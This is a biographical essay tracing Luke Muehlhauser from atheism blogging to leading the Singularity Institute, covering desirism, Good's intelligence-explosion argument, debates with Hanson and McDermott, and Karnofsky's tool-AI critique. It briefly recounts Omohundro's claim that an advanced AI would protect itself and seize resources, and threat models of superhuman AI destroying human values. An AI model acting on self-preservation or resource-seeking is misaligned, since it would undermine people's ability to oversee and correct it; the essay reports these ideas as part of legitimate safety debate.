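# Luke Muehlhauser's move from atheism blogging to leading MIRI, and then to funding AI governance

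## Common Sense Atheism and its author's views, 2007 to 2010

Luke Muehlhauser leads AI governance grantmaking at Coefficient Giving, a funder known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy. AI governance covers the laws, policies, standards and institutions that shape how people develop and use AI. He first found an audience with Common Sense Atheism, a blog on the philosophy of religion that he wrote from late 2008. By late 2011 he was running the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI. The two careers overlapped for a while. In January 2012, Danaylov (2012) introduced him in the interview *Luke Muehlhauser* as both the institute's executive director and the host of a philosophy podcast.

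Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000. Its staff worked towards what they called Friendly AI, a superhuman AI whose goals are reliably good for humans. Yudkowsky also wrote a long series of essays on how people reason and how they could reason better, and the community website LessWrong grew out of them. A reader who came to LessWrong to learn about errors in reasoning would also find arguments about machine intelligence, which is roughly what happened to Muehlhauser.

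Muehlhauser grew up an evangelical Christian. In an account published about four years after he lost his faith, he wrote that he began reading about the historical Jesus to follow Jesus better. Even Christian scholars unsettled him, he wrote, because they dated the gospels to decades after Jesus's death and did not think eyewitnesses had written them. He says that for every atheist book he read five by the best Christian philosophers, and that the atheists still made more sense. On January 11, 2007, at 21, he concluded that there was no God.

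Muehlhauser's break with religion was less clean than the date suggests. A few days after meeting the journalist Nathan Schneider, who was working on a book about proofs of God's existence, he blogged, "I feel like I've been born again, again." Schneider quotes the line in *God in Proof* as though Muehlhauser were welcoming his new atheism. By Muehlhauser's account, he wrote it during a brief relapse, when he tried once more to find God and for a short time thought he was succeeding.

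### The blog and the podcast

In *My Own Story*, a chapter of his online book *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, Muehlhauser writes that he wanted the blog to explain atheism and naturalism (the view that nothing exists beyond the natural world), and that he enjoyed rewriting professional philosophers' papers in plain English. He had no training in philosophy and had left college without a degree. He earned his living setting up computer networks for businesses in Los Angeles and spent the rest of his time writing long book reviews and compiling bibliographies of academic articles, with links to the papers when he could find them.

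For his podcast, Conversations from the Pale Blue Dot, Muehlhauser interviewed philosophers and Christian apologists. He explained in a comment under *lukeprogs excellent podcast* (2010), a blogger's recommendation of the show, that he had first meant to call it "Above Us Only Sky", after the John Lennon lyric, but changed his mind because he wanted theists to feel welcome as guests. In *Conversations from the Pale Blue Dot* (2010), a reviewer at the Secular Frontier blog complained of uneven sound and beginner's slips, such as forgetting to turn off the intro music. But the reviewer found the discussions deeper than those on most podcasts and the guest list impressive. Guests included Graham Oppy, Wes Morriston and Erik Wielenberg, all philosophers who had published on arguments about God.

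Muehlhauser claims that the blog became one of the most popular of its kind. Schneider gives no ranking but describes a large and loyal readership that included many graduate students and professors of philosophy, as well as amateur apologists from both sides. Posts often drew more than a hundred comments, according to Schneider.

### "Who designed the designer?"

In a post that illustrates his approach, Muehlhauser told atheists to stop asking who designed the designer, a common reply to the design argument. The reply holds that if the order of the world needs God to explain it, then God needs explaining too. *Common Sense on Ultimate Explanations*, a theist's response to the post, summarises his two main reasons for rejecting it. Scientists accept explanations that they cannot yet explain in turn, and if every explanation had to be explained before it counted, nothing could ever be explained.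 His third reason was tactical. In a passage quoted by another blogger in *"Who designed the designer?" by Common Sense Atheism* (2011), he urged atheists to ask instead why God is the best explanation, because he thought the theist "won't have a good answer".

The concession did little to weaken his case, because he had a stronger objection. He judged "God did it" by the standards he would apply to any hypothesis and found that it did poorly on all of them. He thought it was implausible from the start, fitted poorly with background knowledge, could not be tested, predicted nothing new, and came from a tradition of supernatural explanation that had repeatedly failed.

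His theist critic liked the post but thought "God did it" was a caricature. He said a careful argument for God has the same form as an argument in theoretical physics, in which some evidence *e* requires an entity *x* with a property *p*, and the arguer then names *x*. If so, one can only check whether the argument is valid and its premises are true, and the question of which explanation is best doesn't arise.

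Muehlhauser answered that his question *was* a question about the premises. He took his examples from William Lane Craig, a philosopher at Biola University in California and probably the most successful Christian debater of the time. Craig's argument from fine-tuning starts from the observation that the universe seems delicately set up to permit life, and it has three steps:

1. Law, chance or design accounts for the fine-tuning.
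2. Law and chance do not.
3. So design does.

Asking why design is the best explanation challenges step 2, because someone has to show that law and chance are worse explanations. Craig's kalam argument reasons from the beginning of the universe to a cause, and the same question applies to its later step, which identifies that cause with God. The critic partly conceded Craig's moral argument but did not concede the kalam, where Craig does argue separately that the cause must be a person.

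Some atheists thought Muehlhauser had conceded too much. One LessWrong reader objected that the old retort can work as a reduction to absurdity, without demanding an explanation for every explanation. If the theist's rule is that complex things need designers, the rule also applies to the designer, and the theist has to deal with the resulting regress. That seems right for any design argument that relies on such a rule. Craig's version works by elimination and doesn't need the rule, so the question Muehlhauser recommended is a better reply to Craig.

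### Criticism of atheists, and confident error

Muehlhauser was harsher about atheists who debated badly, and was willing to embarrass his own side in public. In April 2009 Christopher Hitchens, the journalist who wrote *God Is Not Great*, debated Craig at Biola. Muehlhauser called Hitchens "rambling and incoherent" and wrote that Craig had "spanked Hitchens like a foolish child". Biola University's *Blockbuster debate draws over 10,000 viewers* quoted both remarks and added that most other reactions were more moderate. The Evangelical Philosophical Society's round-up, *William Lane Craig vs. Christopher Hitchens* (2009), credited the blog with perhaps the best atheist response. Both organisations had an obvious motive to welcome an atheist's verdict in Craig's favour, so their attention is little evidence of the review's quality.

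In the same month, Muehlhauser published "How to Debate William Lane Craig", in which he claimed that Craig had won all his debates, mostly against people who lacked either the philosophy or the debating experience. A fellow atheist at Secular Frontier, in *Some (Very Incomplete) Thoughts on Luke Muehlhauser's "How to Debate William Lane Craig"* (2011), agreed with his explanation and advice but not that Craig had won every debate, and listed five opponents who had beaten Craig at least once, including Shelly Kagan and Michael Tooley. In Reasonable Faith's *#155 Debating* (2010), Craig told a correspondent that he had used some of "Luke's stuff" in a class. Schneider cites this as a sign of the respect Muehlhauser had earned, which it is, although the class was a course on debate. In the same reply, Craig said that he mostly ignored internet critics of his arguments because he did not expect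 them to notice anything of substance that scholars had missed.

Muehlhauser connected this severity with his own deconversion. He says in *My Own Story* that it taught him he could be strongly confident of claims for which he had no evidence, and even of "total nonsense". He preferred to call man the "rationalizing animal", a phrase he took from the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga, rather than Aristotle's "rational animal". A rationalizing animal finds reasons for what it already believes. If this describes people in general, leaving a church does not cure it, and Muehlhauser told Schneider that "irrationality and non-rationality are not religious conditions."

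He claims to have spent as much time on poor thinking among atheists as among theists. The proportion is hard to check, but readers noticed that he criticised atheists too. One of them, in *Common Sense Atheism* (2011), praised him for saying that some atheists are biased towards not wanting God to exist, and that atheists lose debates partly because they misunderstand the position they attack.

He also believed that having once said "oops" about God made it easier to change his mind later, and that he was then quick to revise his views on free will, metaethics (the study of what moral claims mean and what could make them true) and political libertarianism. He wrote this after joining the Singularity Institute, for an audience that prized changing one's mind, and stories told to such an audience tend to make the first reversal look like practice for the later ones. His posts on Hitchens and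 Craig are better evidence of his willingness to change his mind, since he wrote them more than a year before he found LessWrong.

### Ethics without God

Muehlhauser grew up believing that morality, meaning and purpose all depended on God. He says that after losing his religion he didn't know what to believe instead or what to do with his life, and he used the blog to look for answers. The problem of morality without God also came up constantly in the debates he followed. Craig's moral argument has two premises: without God there are no objective moral values, and there are objective moral values. An atheist who accepts the second has to explain how the first could be false.

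In ethics, Muehlhauser turned to desire utilitarianism, later renamed desirism, a theory developed by Alonzo Fyfe, who wrote the blog Atheist Ethicist. He and Fyfe discussed it in Muehlhauser's second podcast, Morality in the Real World. *What Is Desirism?* (2011), by a blogger called Garren, is the clearest short outline. Muehlhauser commented there that it seemed a correct interpretation of some central parts of the theory.

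Fyfe holds that beliefs and desires determine what a person tries to do. Someone who wants a cookie and believes it is in the left jar will open the left jar, unless they have a stronger conflicting desire. In his view, nobody acts from duty against all of their desires, which Kant thought moral action required. Changing how other people behave therefore requires changing their beliefs or desires, and the ordinary tools for changing desires are praise and condemnation.

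To say that Sam ought to do something is to say that there is a reason to do it, and in Fyfe's view desires are the only reasons for action. Fyfe evaluates desires before acts, to avoid the apparent conclusion that Sam ought to do whatever Sam wants, which would be fatal to morality. A good desire tends to fulfil other desires, including other people's, and a bad one tends to thwart them. "Sam ought to do X" then means that people ought to have certain desires, and that those desires would lead Sam to do X. For example, almost everyone has desires that other people's lies would thwart, so almost everyone has a reason to instil an aversion to lying in others.

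The older name misled readers. Utilitarians normally want to maximise something, so readers took Fyfe to mean that we should maximise the total fulfilment of desires. Fyfe (2009) rejected that reading in *Why Desire Fulfillment Matters*. If a person desires that P, what matters to them is that P is true. A mother who wants her child to be healthy cares about the child's health, and would not be content with a pill that removed her desire. One adherent, commenting under Garren's outline, said the word "utilitarianism" was dropped because the theory has no utility to maximise.

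Desirism is attractive as a reply to Craig because it offers moral facts that do not involve God. Whether one desire tends to thwart others is a fact about a relation, like the earth's orbit around the sun, and it does not depend on what anyone thinks. But Craig probably would not accept these facts as the objective values he had in mind. They depend on which desires exist, so a population with very different desires could have different virtues. One commenter on Garren's post raised this dependence and confessed to being "eternally confused" about what desirists meant by "good". Motivation is another difficulty. As Garren reads the theory, people who lack good desires will feel no inner pull towards acquiring them, and only pressure from others can supply one. A believer who thinks that morality binds people whether or not anyone presses them will feel that Fyfe is describing something other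 than morality.

Muehlhauser soon moved on from desirism. He later told LessWrong readers that he had run out of energy before he and Fyfe could explain it properly in their podcast. He still thought it more accurate than many rivals, but he now found moral vocabulary so confused that he would rather talk about reasons, motives and utility functions, which assign numbers to outcomes according to how much an agent prefers them. When a reader asked what his views on ethics implied for Friendly AI, he said he did not know and was still catching up with the literature.

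Schneider met Muehlhauser in the middle of this change, while in Los Angeles to attend Craig's classes. They talked for seven hours, mostly about proofs of God, until Muehlhauser began to ask about Schneider's own Catholicism. Schneider tried to talk about love, community and mystery, but Muehlhauser gently kept asking what that meant in terms of proofs, and Schneider left feeling like "a living contradiction". Even so, Schneider thought Muehlhauser's great strength was explaining arguments clearly and fairly. He also reported Muehlhauser's regret that, without a degree, he could not go to graduate school and become a professor. Schneider noticed that Muehlhauser was losing interest in religion as he grew more settled in his new worldview, and was writing and thinking more about artificial intelligence, metaethics and neuroscience.

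That remark is not evidence that Muehlhauser was interested in AI before he found LessWrong, which he recalls doing in mid-2010. Schneider says that both men were twenty-six when they met. Muehlhauser was 21 in January 2007, so if Schneider has the age right, they met no earlier than January 2011, when Muehlhauser had already been reading LessWrong for some months. On the site, he came across a 1965 paragraph by the mathematician I. J. Good.

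## The argument that changed his mind, 2010 to 2012

Good, who had worked with Alan Turing as a wartime codebreaker, imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpassed every human at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better ones. This would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind, and people would never need to invent anything again after the first ultraintelligent machine.

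"Good's paragraph ran me over like a train," Muehlhauser wrote on LessWrong in 2011, and he repeated the line in *My Own Story*. He found the paragraph clearly true, and thought it followed from things he already believed but hadn't put together. He explained what came next as belief propagation, which means carrying a change in one belief through to all the beliefs that depend on it. He thought most people do this badly. His friend Will Newsome told him he seemed to have "two copies of the Take Ideas Seriously gene".

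Muehlhauser says Good's paragraph convinced him before he read Yudkowsky in depth. After reading it, he spent a week looking for counterarguments, then accepted that an intelligence explosion was likely as long as scientific progress continued. He then put his other projects on hold and spent a month reading almost everything Yudkowsky had written. He also found articles by Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, and Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who had argued that an advanced AI with almost any goal would try to protect itself and acquire resources.

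He also did not need Yudkowsky to tell him that the machines might be dangerous. Before he read Yudkowsky on the complexity of value, the claim that human values cannot be captured by a short, simple rule and so a machine will not share them by default, he had read David Hume, who held that reason can tell us how to get what we want but not what to want. He had also read the psychologist Joshua Greene, who traces many moral judgments to emotional responses that evolution gave our species. If they are right, a machine could be extremely intelligent without caring about anything humans care about.

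Muehlhauser's account of the week he spent on counterarguments doesn't name any of them, so it is hard to judge how severely he tested the argument. One LessWrong reader asked him what he had found and whether he had missed anything.

Better evidence of his views is the summary of his philosophical positions that he posted in February 2011 and called his "web of beliefs". Most of it is about knowledge, language and ethics, and it does not mention Good or argue for an intelligence explosion. AI comes up mainly at the end, where he wrote that his research had recently turned to how one should design the motives of a self-improving superintelligent machine. He was still explaining his ethics with Fyfe. When a reader asked why he kept up the blog if he thought theism was settled, he said it was mostly for outreach. He now found philosophy of religion "thunderously boring", but forced himself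 to post on it about once a week, down from five times, to avoid losing 95% of his audience.

So the post supports his later account of where his interests went, but it suggests a slower change than the "immediate and transforming" response he describes in *My Own Story*. The Singularity Institute had also already hired him when he published his list of what followed from Good's paragraph. By then he'd had about a year to work out the implications, and he may have remembered reaching some of them sooner than he did.

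### The argument and its consequences

Muehlhauser did not say which of his existing beliefs implied an intelligence explosion. Good's paragraph, together with the naturalism he had defended on his blog, suggests something like this:

1. The brain is a physical system that produces intelligence, so a machine could in principle match or exceed it.
2. If scientific progress continues, people will eventually build a machine that is better than they are at every intellectual task.
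3. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so that machine could design a better one.
4. Its successors will keep designing better machines, quickly and without soon reaching a limit.
5. So an intelligence explosion is likely if scientific progress continues.
6. An arbitrary AI would almost certainly not share human values.
7. So an intelligence explosion will probably go badly for humans unless someone first works out how to give the machine good values.

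A naturalist will easily accept premise 1, and premise 3 is close to a matter of definition. Premise 4 is much harder to accept, and Good simply asserted it. If each redesign makes a machine 10% more capable, it will be a hundred times as capable after about 49 redesigns, which is an explosion. But suppose improvements get harder to find, so that the first redesign adds 10% of the original machine's capability, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on. Then the total gain never exceeds 20%, so there is no explosion even though premise 3 still holds.

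Muehlhauser listed nine consequences of the argument and said there were more. Some follow quite directly. If the argument is sound, scientific progress can destroy the world, and without a God nobody will step in to prevent it. If someone has to specify a machine's values, moral theory is "an urgent engineering problem".

Other items on the list need premises that are not in Good's paragraph. Muehlhauser concluded that strong technological determinism was true, meaning that technology would swamp purely social factors. For that to be true, laws, companies and governments would have to make little difference to who builds the first such machine or how carefully they build it. An intelligence explosion might well overwhelm social institutions once it was under way, but they could still matter a great deal beforehand. The conclusion is a surprising one for Muehlhauser to have reached, given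 that he now funds work on AI policy.

He also decided that philosophy of religion no longer deserved his time, a fairly modest conclusion that required only that he could do something more useful. He concluded, more ambitiously, that his best options were to work on reducing AI risk or to make a lot of money and donate it to people who did. For that, he had to believe that someone could reduce the risk, that his own work or money would help, and that it wouldn't do more good in another cause.

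To illustrate with invented numbers, in a world of 7 billion people, a career that lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million saves 7,000 lives in expectation, while one that lowers it by one in ten billion saves 0.7. If the work turns out to be useless, it saves nobody, and if it helps someone build a dangerous machine sooner, it does harm. Someone could accept the whole argument for an intelligence explosion and still have no idea which of these outcomes describes their own career.

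### Which belief should give way?

Finding that two beliefs conflict does not tell you which one to drop. Consider someone who holds the following probabilities, again invented:

- Scientific progress continues through the century: 0.9.
- If it does, people build machines that are better than humans at designing machines: 0.8.
- If they do, those machines improve themselves fast enough to leave humans far behind: 0.8.

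Together these give an intelligence explosion by that route a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.58. Suppose this person has also been assuming, without much thought, that the chance of any intelligence explosion is 0.05. The two estimates are inconsistent, so at least one has to change. They could follow Muehlhauser and raise the 0.05 to at least 0.58. Or they could decide that they had been careless about the steps and lower the last two probabilities to 0.5 and 0.11, which brings the product back to about 0.05. They could also settle somewhere in between. All of these revisions are consistent, and probability theory gives no reason to prefer one over another.

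The choice should depend on how good their reasons were for each number. In Muehlhauser's favour, someone who has never considered an intelligence explosion has no strong reason to think it unlikely, and so should revise that belief readily. But that person probably hasn't thought hard about how quickly machines could improve themselves either, so the third probability deserves as much suspicion as the 0.05.

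Muehlhauser was confident in this kind of calculation at the time. In the February 2011 post, he wrote that Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives a single correct answer to how strongly one should believe something. A reader objected that most beliefs come from brain processes that nobody can inspect, and that a number from a formal calculation describes the calculation rather than the belief. Muehlhauser replied that he adjusts his beliefs towards the calculated result when he has time to work it out, and agreed that the process remains messy.

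### Objections from LessWrong

The LessWrong commenter XiXiDu asked what evidence could have prepared Muehlhauser to change his mind because of a single paragraph, and then to devote his whole life to the possibility it described. Another commenter, Giles, answered that the paragraph had acted as a big sign pointing to an inconsistency already in Muehlhauser's beliefs, rather than as evidence. Giles added that an offhand remark on another subject could have had the same effect.

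That is a good answer to the question about the paragraph's length, but it doesn't settle whether the beliefs it pointed to were well founded. Giles admitted that Muehlhauser had not explained why they implied an intelligence explosion. XiXiDu pressed the point, saying that grey goo and antimatter weapons sounded sane to XiXiDu too. XiXiDu lacked the education to tell such ideas from an intelligence explosion, and so wanted a larger, expert audience to review them. Without that review, people might be persuaded by the enormous stakes.

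XiXiDu also asked what evidence could count against an intelligence explosion. One reader's list included finding that the brain was already close to the physical limits of computation, or that its algorithms could not be improved. A sceptic replied that the brain, running on 20 watts, might already be only a few orders of magnitude short of the thermodynamic limit. By the sceptic's own figures, though, the gap is roughly a thousandfold, and a machine could use more than 20 watts.

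Other commenters doubted the advice to connect one's beliefs. One pointed out that it matters more for beliefs to be correct than consistent. Physicists keep both general relativity and quantum mechanics, which conflict, because each describes part of the world very well, and forcing them into agreement too early would make physics worse. Another thought that keeping beliefs in separate compartments protects people from their own mistakes, since a man who believes he is going to heaven may still take penicillin for his pneumonia. Someone replied that the same separation lets him go on believing in heaven, because he never has to hold that belief to the standard he applies to medicine.

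Both points seem right for medicine and religion alike, and the safest policy probably depends on the action. A wrong belief does little harm if it only changes what someone reads for a month, but it does more if it decides their career, so that decision needs better evidence.

### One epic mission for another?

Muehlhauser raised the most personal objection himself in *My Own Story*, where he imagines a critic who is not surprised by any of this. The critic says that Muehlhauser grew up believing he had to help save humanity before a super-powerful being arrived, lost his faith and with it his sense of purpose, and then regained both through a story about superintelligent machines.

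He first replies that this is psychologizing and has no bearing on the evidence about AI, but he concedes that facts about his psychology are some evidence about how far to trust what he writes. He then says the story is only partly accurate. As an evangelical he was committed in theory to Christ's return, but he does not recall feeling that it was imminent or that he was on a cosmic mission. He admits to being drawn to "epic" things, such as the rock band Muse and the film *Avatar*.

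In his last reply, he appeals to social proof. He says some readers of Common Sense Atheism had thought the subject kooky, but took it more seriously because he did, and followed him to LessWrong. He adds that the Singularity Institute's staff had seen how committed he was to changing his mind when he was wrong. This is his weakest reply. The readers had learned to trust him on a different subject, arguments about God, and if they changed their minds because he had, their agreement is not independent of his. He seems to have known that he hadn't fully answered the charge, and asked readers to take him with "a solid serving of salt".

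The charge is strongest where readers have to rely on his judgment, as they do with the week of counterarguments, and much weaker where he gives reasons they can check.

Some prominent atheists gave him a friendly hearing. Chris Hallquist, an atheist blogger, published a guest post in which Muehlhauser laid out the issues for sceptics and left them to reach their own conclusions. Richard Carrier, a historian and atheist author, recommended the post as the one thing to read on the subject and a model of how to approach speculative claims. Carrier was praising Muehlhauser's method, not necessarily agreeing with his conclusions.

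Carrier's readers were less impressed. One, who had worked in AI for about 15 years, wrote that the field's successes depended on tight constraints and endless human tweaking. The reader said Siri could pull up a map but could not explain why driving off a cliff might be a bad idea. Current language models can explain this easily, so the example is out of date. Another reader, a programmer, objected to premise 4, expecting AI to arrive through slow, incremental improvement. Better models alone do not refute that objection.

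### The missing case

In *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* (2013), Muehlhauser tried to explain why he had come to take the idea seriously and what people could do to prepare. He claimed that machines would surpass human intelligence this century, and distinguished this claim from the work of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who extrapolated from accelerating trends in technology. Good's argument depends only on a machine being able to improve its own design, not on technology in general accelerating.

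The more academic version is "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", which he wrote with Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute for *Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2012 collection edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues. Before he was involved, Salamon and Bostrom (2011) had outlined a chapter under the same title in *The Intelligence Explosion*, with sections on the assumptions, the evidence and why the idea mattered. The chapter therefore shows how the institute defended the idea, but it is a poor guide to what had persuaded Muehlhauser in 2010.

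Muehlhauser and Salamon argued that there is a substantial chance that people will create human-level AI before 2100, and that if they do, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow through an intelligence explosion. They also argued that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything humans value, while a controlled one could do enormous good.

They acknowledged that experts have a poor record of predicting when AI will arrive, and did not commit to a date. They considered what might slow progress, such as hardware no longer getting cheaper or society collapsing, and what might speed it up, such as better algorithms, larger datasets and the commercial rewards of getting there first. To support the second claim, they described the advantages a digital mind would have over a brain. Nerve fibres carry signals at no more than about 75 metres per second, and electronic signals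 can travel millions of times faster. A program can also run on more hardware, copy itself and edit its own code. For the third claim, they argued that humans would have nothing to offer machines that were better at everything, and that such machines might destroy what we value as a side effect of pursuing some other goal.

This is far more than Good offered. The comparison with brains makes it plausible that machines could greatly outperform people, even if nobody can say when, but it gives less support to the claim that each improvement will make the next one easy enough to find.

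The economist Robin Hanson replied in the same volume. He didn't dispute the timing or likelihood of advanced AI because he thought those details were mostly irrelevant. He argued that as change accelerates, each generation lives to see more powerful descendants with values it dislikes, and that it doesn't matter much whether those descendants are machines or "biological meat". Parents have always tried to pass on their values, with modest success. Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted the world to slow down until someone could guarantee the values of its successors, and Hanson called people who want this "value totalitarians". Their plan would require every team building AI to agree on good values, or the first successful team to stop all the others. Hanson doubted that this was feasible and distrusted the concentration of power it would take, but he agreed that it should be among the options considered.

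Hanson's worry about power is serious and does not depend on his analogy with children, which is weaker. Children who reject their parents' politics still inherit a human brain and usually want friendship, comfort and respect. If Muehlhauser was right about Hume and Greene, an arbitrary AI would start with none of that. He and Hanson disagree largely about how many human traits our machine descendants would inherit without anyone having to build them in.

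Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, had a more technical objection. The philosopher David Chalmers had argued that AI would lead to an intelligence explosion if people built it by an "extendible method", one that they can easily improve to yield more intelligent systems. McDermott criticised that argument in *Response to 'The Singularity' by David Chalmers* (2012), and his *Theorem (informal statement)* (2012) contends that no such methods exist unless P = NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some power of the problem's size, and NP is the class whose solutions a computer can check in such a time. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, so if McDermott was right, extendible methods probably do not exist.

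Muehlhauser and Salamon agreed that P probably does not equal NP, but denied that this mattered. McDermott's definition required each improved program to solve, in a reasonable time, every problem of a given size in one of the hardest classes in NP. An intelligence explosion requires only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans, who cannot solve all those problems either. Muehlhauser reported on LessWrong that he had sent McDermott the rebuttal and McDermott agreed with it. A reader pointed out that McDermott had also complained that Chalmers never showed existing methods to be extendible *enough*, which again concerns premise 4. Muehlhauser acknowledged that the rebuttal did not cover everything in the paper, and referred the reader to Chalmers's reply.

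By 2026 there was direct evidence on Good's premise that machines could design better machines. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the AI company Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led about 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Claude models supplied the ratings. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities needed for AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. Models did worse at work that required judgment, and METR's staff did not find any of the model-designed evaluations useful. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was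 progressing roughly twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. AI is therefore already helping to design its successors, well before any machine has met Good's definition by surpassing people at everything. Whether the gains will compound is less certain. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if they do, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

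## From visiting fellow to executive director, 2011 to 2015

The argument had persuaded Muehlhauser to work on AI risk, but he almost didn't apply to the institute that specialised in it. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, he recalled in December 2011 that he had assumed he "wasn't special enough" even to be a visiting fellow, an unpaid, temporary position. Louie Helm, a former visiting fellow, called him on Skype and talked him into applying. After the institute accepted him, he quit his IT job and, in April 2011, moved to the San Francisco Bay Area. By his own count, he went from first contact to executive director in nine months.

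### The appointment

The Singularity Institute expected people to volunteer before it would hire them. Muehlhauser said in an interview on MIRI's website that, as a volunteer, he had helped run a one-week rationality camp in Berkeley for more than 20 people, taught at a longer one, written dozens of articles for LessWrong and built a website about the intelligence explosion. He had also led the writing of the institute's first strategic plan, which took him over a hundred hours because he met every member of staff and kept revising the draft until they could all support it.

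The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) aimed to solve open problems in Friendly AI, attract more people and money, and make the organisation work better. To meet the third aim, the institute committed to publishing audited accounts, adopting a conflict-of-interest policy and giving every employee a job description. Most charities would already have had these things by the time they were eleven years old, as the institute then was.

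The board approved the plan in August 2011, and that month Yudkowsky asked LessWrong readers to help pay for Muehlhauser's job. He wrote that the institute "desperately needs someone who is not me" to write about cognitive science for a popular audience, and invited donors to put "Yay for Luke!" on their cheques. The summer appeal had raised $31,000 of its $125,000 target by then, and the institute had matching funds to double donations. The appeal finished with $250,000. On September 1, the institute hired Muehlhauser as a research fellow and Helm as director of development. It then had eight full-time staff, who cost $368,000 a year.

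Muehlhauser had been a researcher for two months when the institute made him executive director in November 2011. He announced the appointment the same day in *Q&A with new Executive Director of Singularity Institute* (2011), a post inviting questions from LessWrong readers. The position opened because Michael Vassar, the president, was starting a personalised medicine company. Vassar kept his title and continued to promote the institute's work, but he had offered to give up his salary.

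Muehlhauser said only that he was "the favorite choice for the job". When a reader asked whether promoting a recent intern would look bad, he replied that the institute put people where they could do the most good and did not make them "pay their dues". Michael Anissimov, a long-time employee, also called the promotion a sign of meritocracy, but added that the field had so few dedicated and productive people that anyone who joined them could soon have influence. That makes the promotion easier to understand and somewhat less impressive, since it is easier to stand out among so few people. The new plan recommended advertising jobs to find the best candidates, whereas Muehlhauser had risen from among the volunteers.

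Another reader asked why Muehlhauser thought his talents lay in management, which would leave him less time to read, write and think. He had wondered about this too. He had never managed anyone, and later said the uncertainty of the job had put him off. He also admitted that the research team "took a hit" when he left it. The institute was giving up one of its four research fellows and could not easily replace him, because it had recently tried out several other researchers without success.

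Yudkowsky gave the plainest reason for doing so when he wrote in 2012 that he lacked the ability to run the institute himself and had known it, and that the people he had hoped would run it had not succeeded either. If he was right, the institute needed a competent manager more than a fourth researcher.

### Whether to publish in journals

Before he arrived, Muehlhauser worried mainly that the institute hardly ever published in academic journals. In March 2011 he wrote a long LessWrong post on how it could start. He thought journal articles would make the institute more credible, reassure donors and save the staff from answering the same questions repeatedly. He also thought they would present the problems in language other researchers understood, so that some might help solve them.

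Muehlhauser used Yudkowsky's work to show what publishing in a journal would require. In a 2004 paper, Yudkowsky had proposed that an AI should act on people's "extrapolated volition", roughly what they would want if they knew more and thought better. His example was someone who picks box A, believing it contains a diamond that is actually in box B. Muehlhauser pointed out that philosophers would say this person wants the diamond as an end and box A only as a means, so more information changes which box they choose but not what they ultimately want. Yudkowsky also used "extrapolation" for a different process, in which people grow and their ultimate wants change. For a journal, Yudkowsky would need to distinguish the two processes and cite the large literature on each.

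A few weeks later Muehlhauser changed his mind. In *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals*, written in April 2011, he argued that work Yudkowsky and Bostrom had posted online had attracted more attention than their journal articles. He also argued that writing for journals was slow and expensive, that reviewers disliked novelty, and that the institute could instead influence academics who already knew how to get published. In December he added that publication took between four months and two years, and that authors spent much of that time adjusting sentences after the important work was done.

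Readers defended peer review. One said that reviewers' criticisms turn a pretty good paper into a really good one, and that review stops authors from misdescribing rival positions or citing only the literature that suits them. An expert can check for these faults, but other readers need some sign that somebody has. Someone else replied that Grigori Perelman had simply posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online, and was told that one remarkable exception does not refute a general rule.

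Muehlhauser's better example was the Polymath Project. In 2009 the mathematician Tim Gowers put an unsolved problem on his blog and invited anyone to help. In 37 days, 27 people wrote 800 comments and solved a harder problem that included the original one. Muehlhauser said LessWrong had made progress on decision theory, the study of how to choose well, in much the same way. But open collaboration works especially well in mathematics because participants can check each step. Nobody can check a forecast about superhuman AI step by step, so outside review matters more for such forecasts.

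In practice, he soon departed from his April position. In the comments under the December video, he agreed with a critic that many people's real reason for rejecting the institute was probably that it published too little research. He estimated that its staff had ideas for 30 to 40 unwritten papers. By May 2012 he was promising more peer-reviewed publications that year than in all previous years combined, and the institute had hired the philosopher Rachael Briggs to write up Yudkowsky's decision theory for a leading journal.

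### Karnofsky on Friendly AI

In May 2012 the institute received its most thorough criticism, from Holden Karnofsky, co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. People had repeatedly asked GiveWell to assess the institute. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) declined to recommend it and set out three objections to its view of AI.

Karnofsky began by supposing that the institute had designed a superhuman AI and proved to its own satisfaction that the AI was Friendly, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the proof. He still put the chance of catastrophe above 90% if anyone switched the machine on. The formal definition of Friendliness might not capture the values its designers had in mind, or those values might turn out to be terrible. The AI might also have good values but a mistaken picture of the world. He cited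 the LessWrong commenter Wei Dai's comparison with cryptography, where experts still find errors in published security proofs after decades of practice. His underlying point was that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

Muehlhauser had started from almost the same observation. In the December video he said that people cannot try an intelligence explosion and see how it turns out, so researchers had to become rational enough to get the answer right beforehand. Karnofsky concluded instead that they should not rely on doing so, which seems safer, provided there is some way to proceed by experiment.

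He thought that "tool" AI provided one. Google Maps works out the best route and displays it, but does not drive the car. A tool calculates which action would score highest on some measure and reports the result to a person, while an agent makes the same calculation and then takes the action. Karnofsky believed that programmers could nearly always separate the two steps, and that a superhuman tool could help people design a safe agent. He complained that the institute simply assumed advanced AI would be an agent. One of his examples was the chapter by Muehlhauser and Salamon, which the institute's supporters had given him as the best statement of its position. The chapter had only about a sentence on machines that just answer questions.

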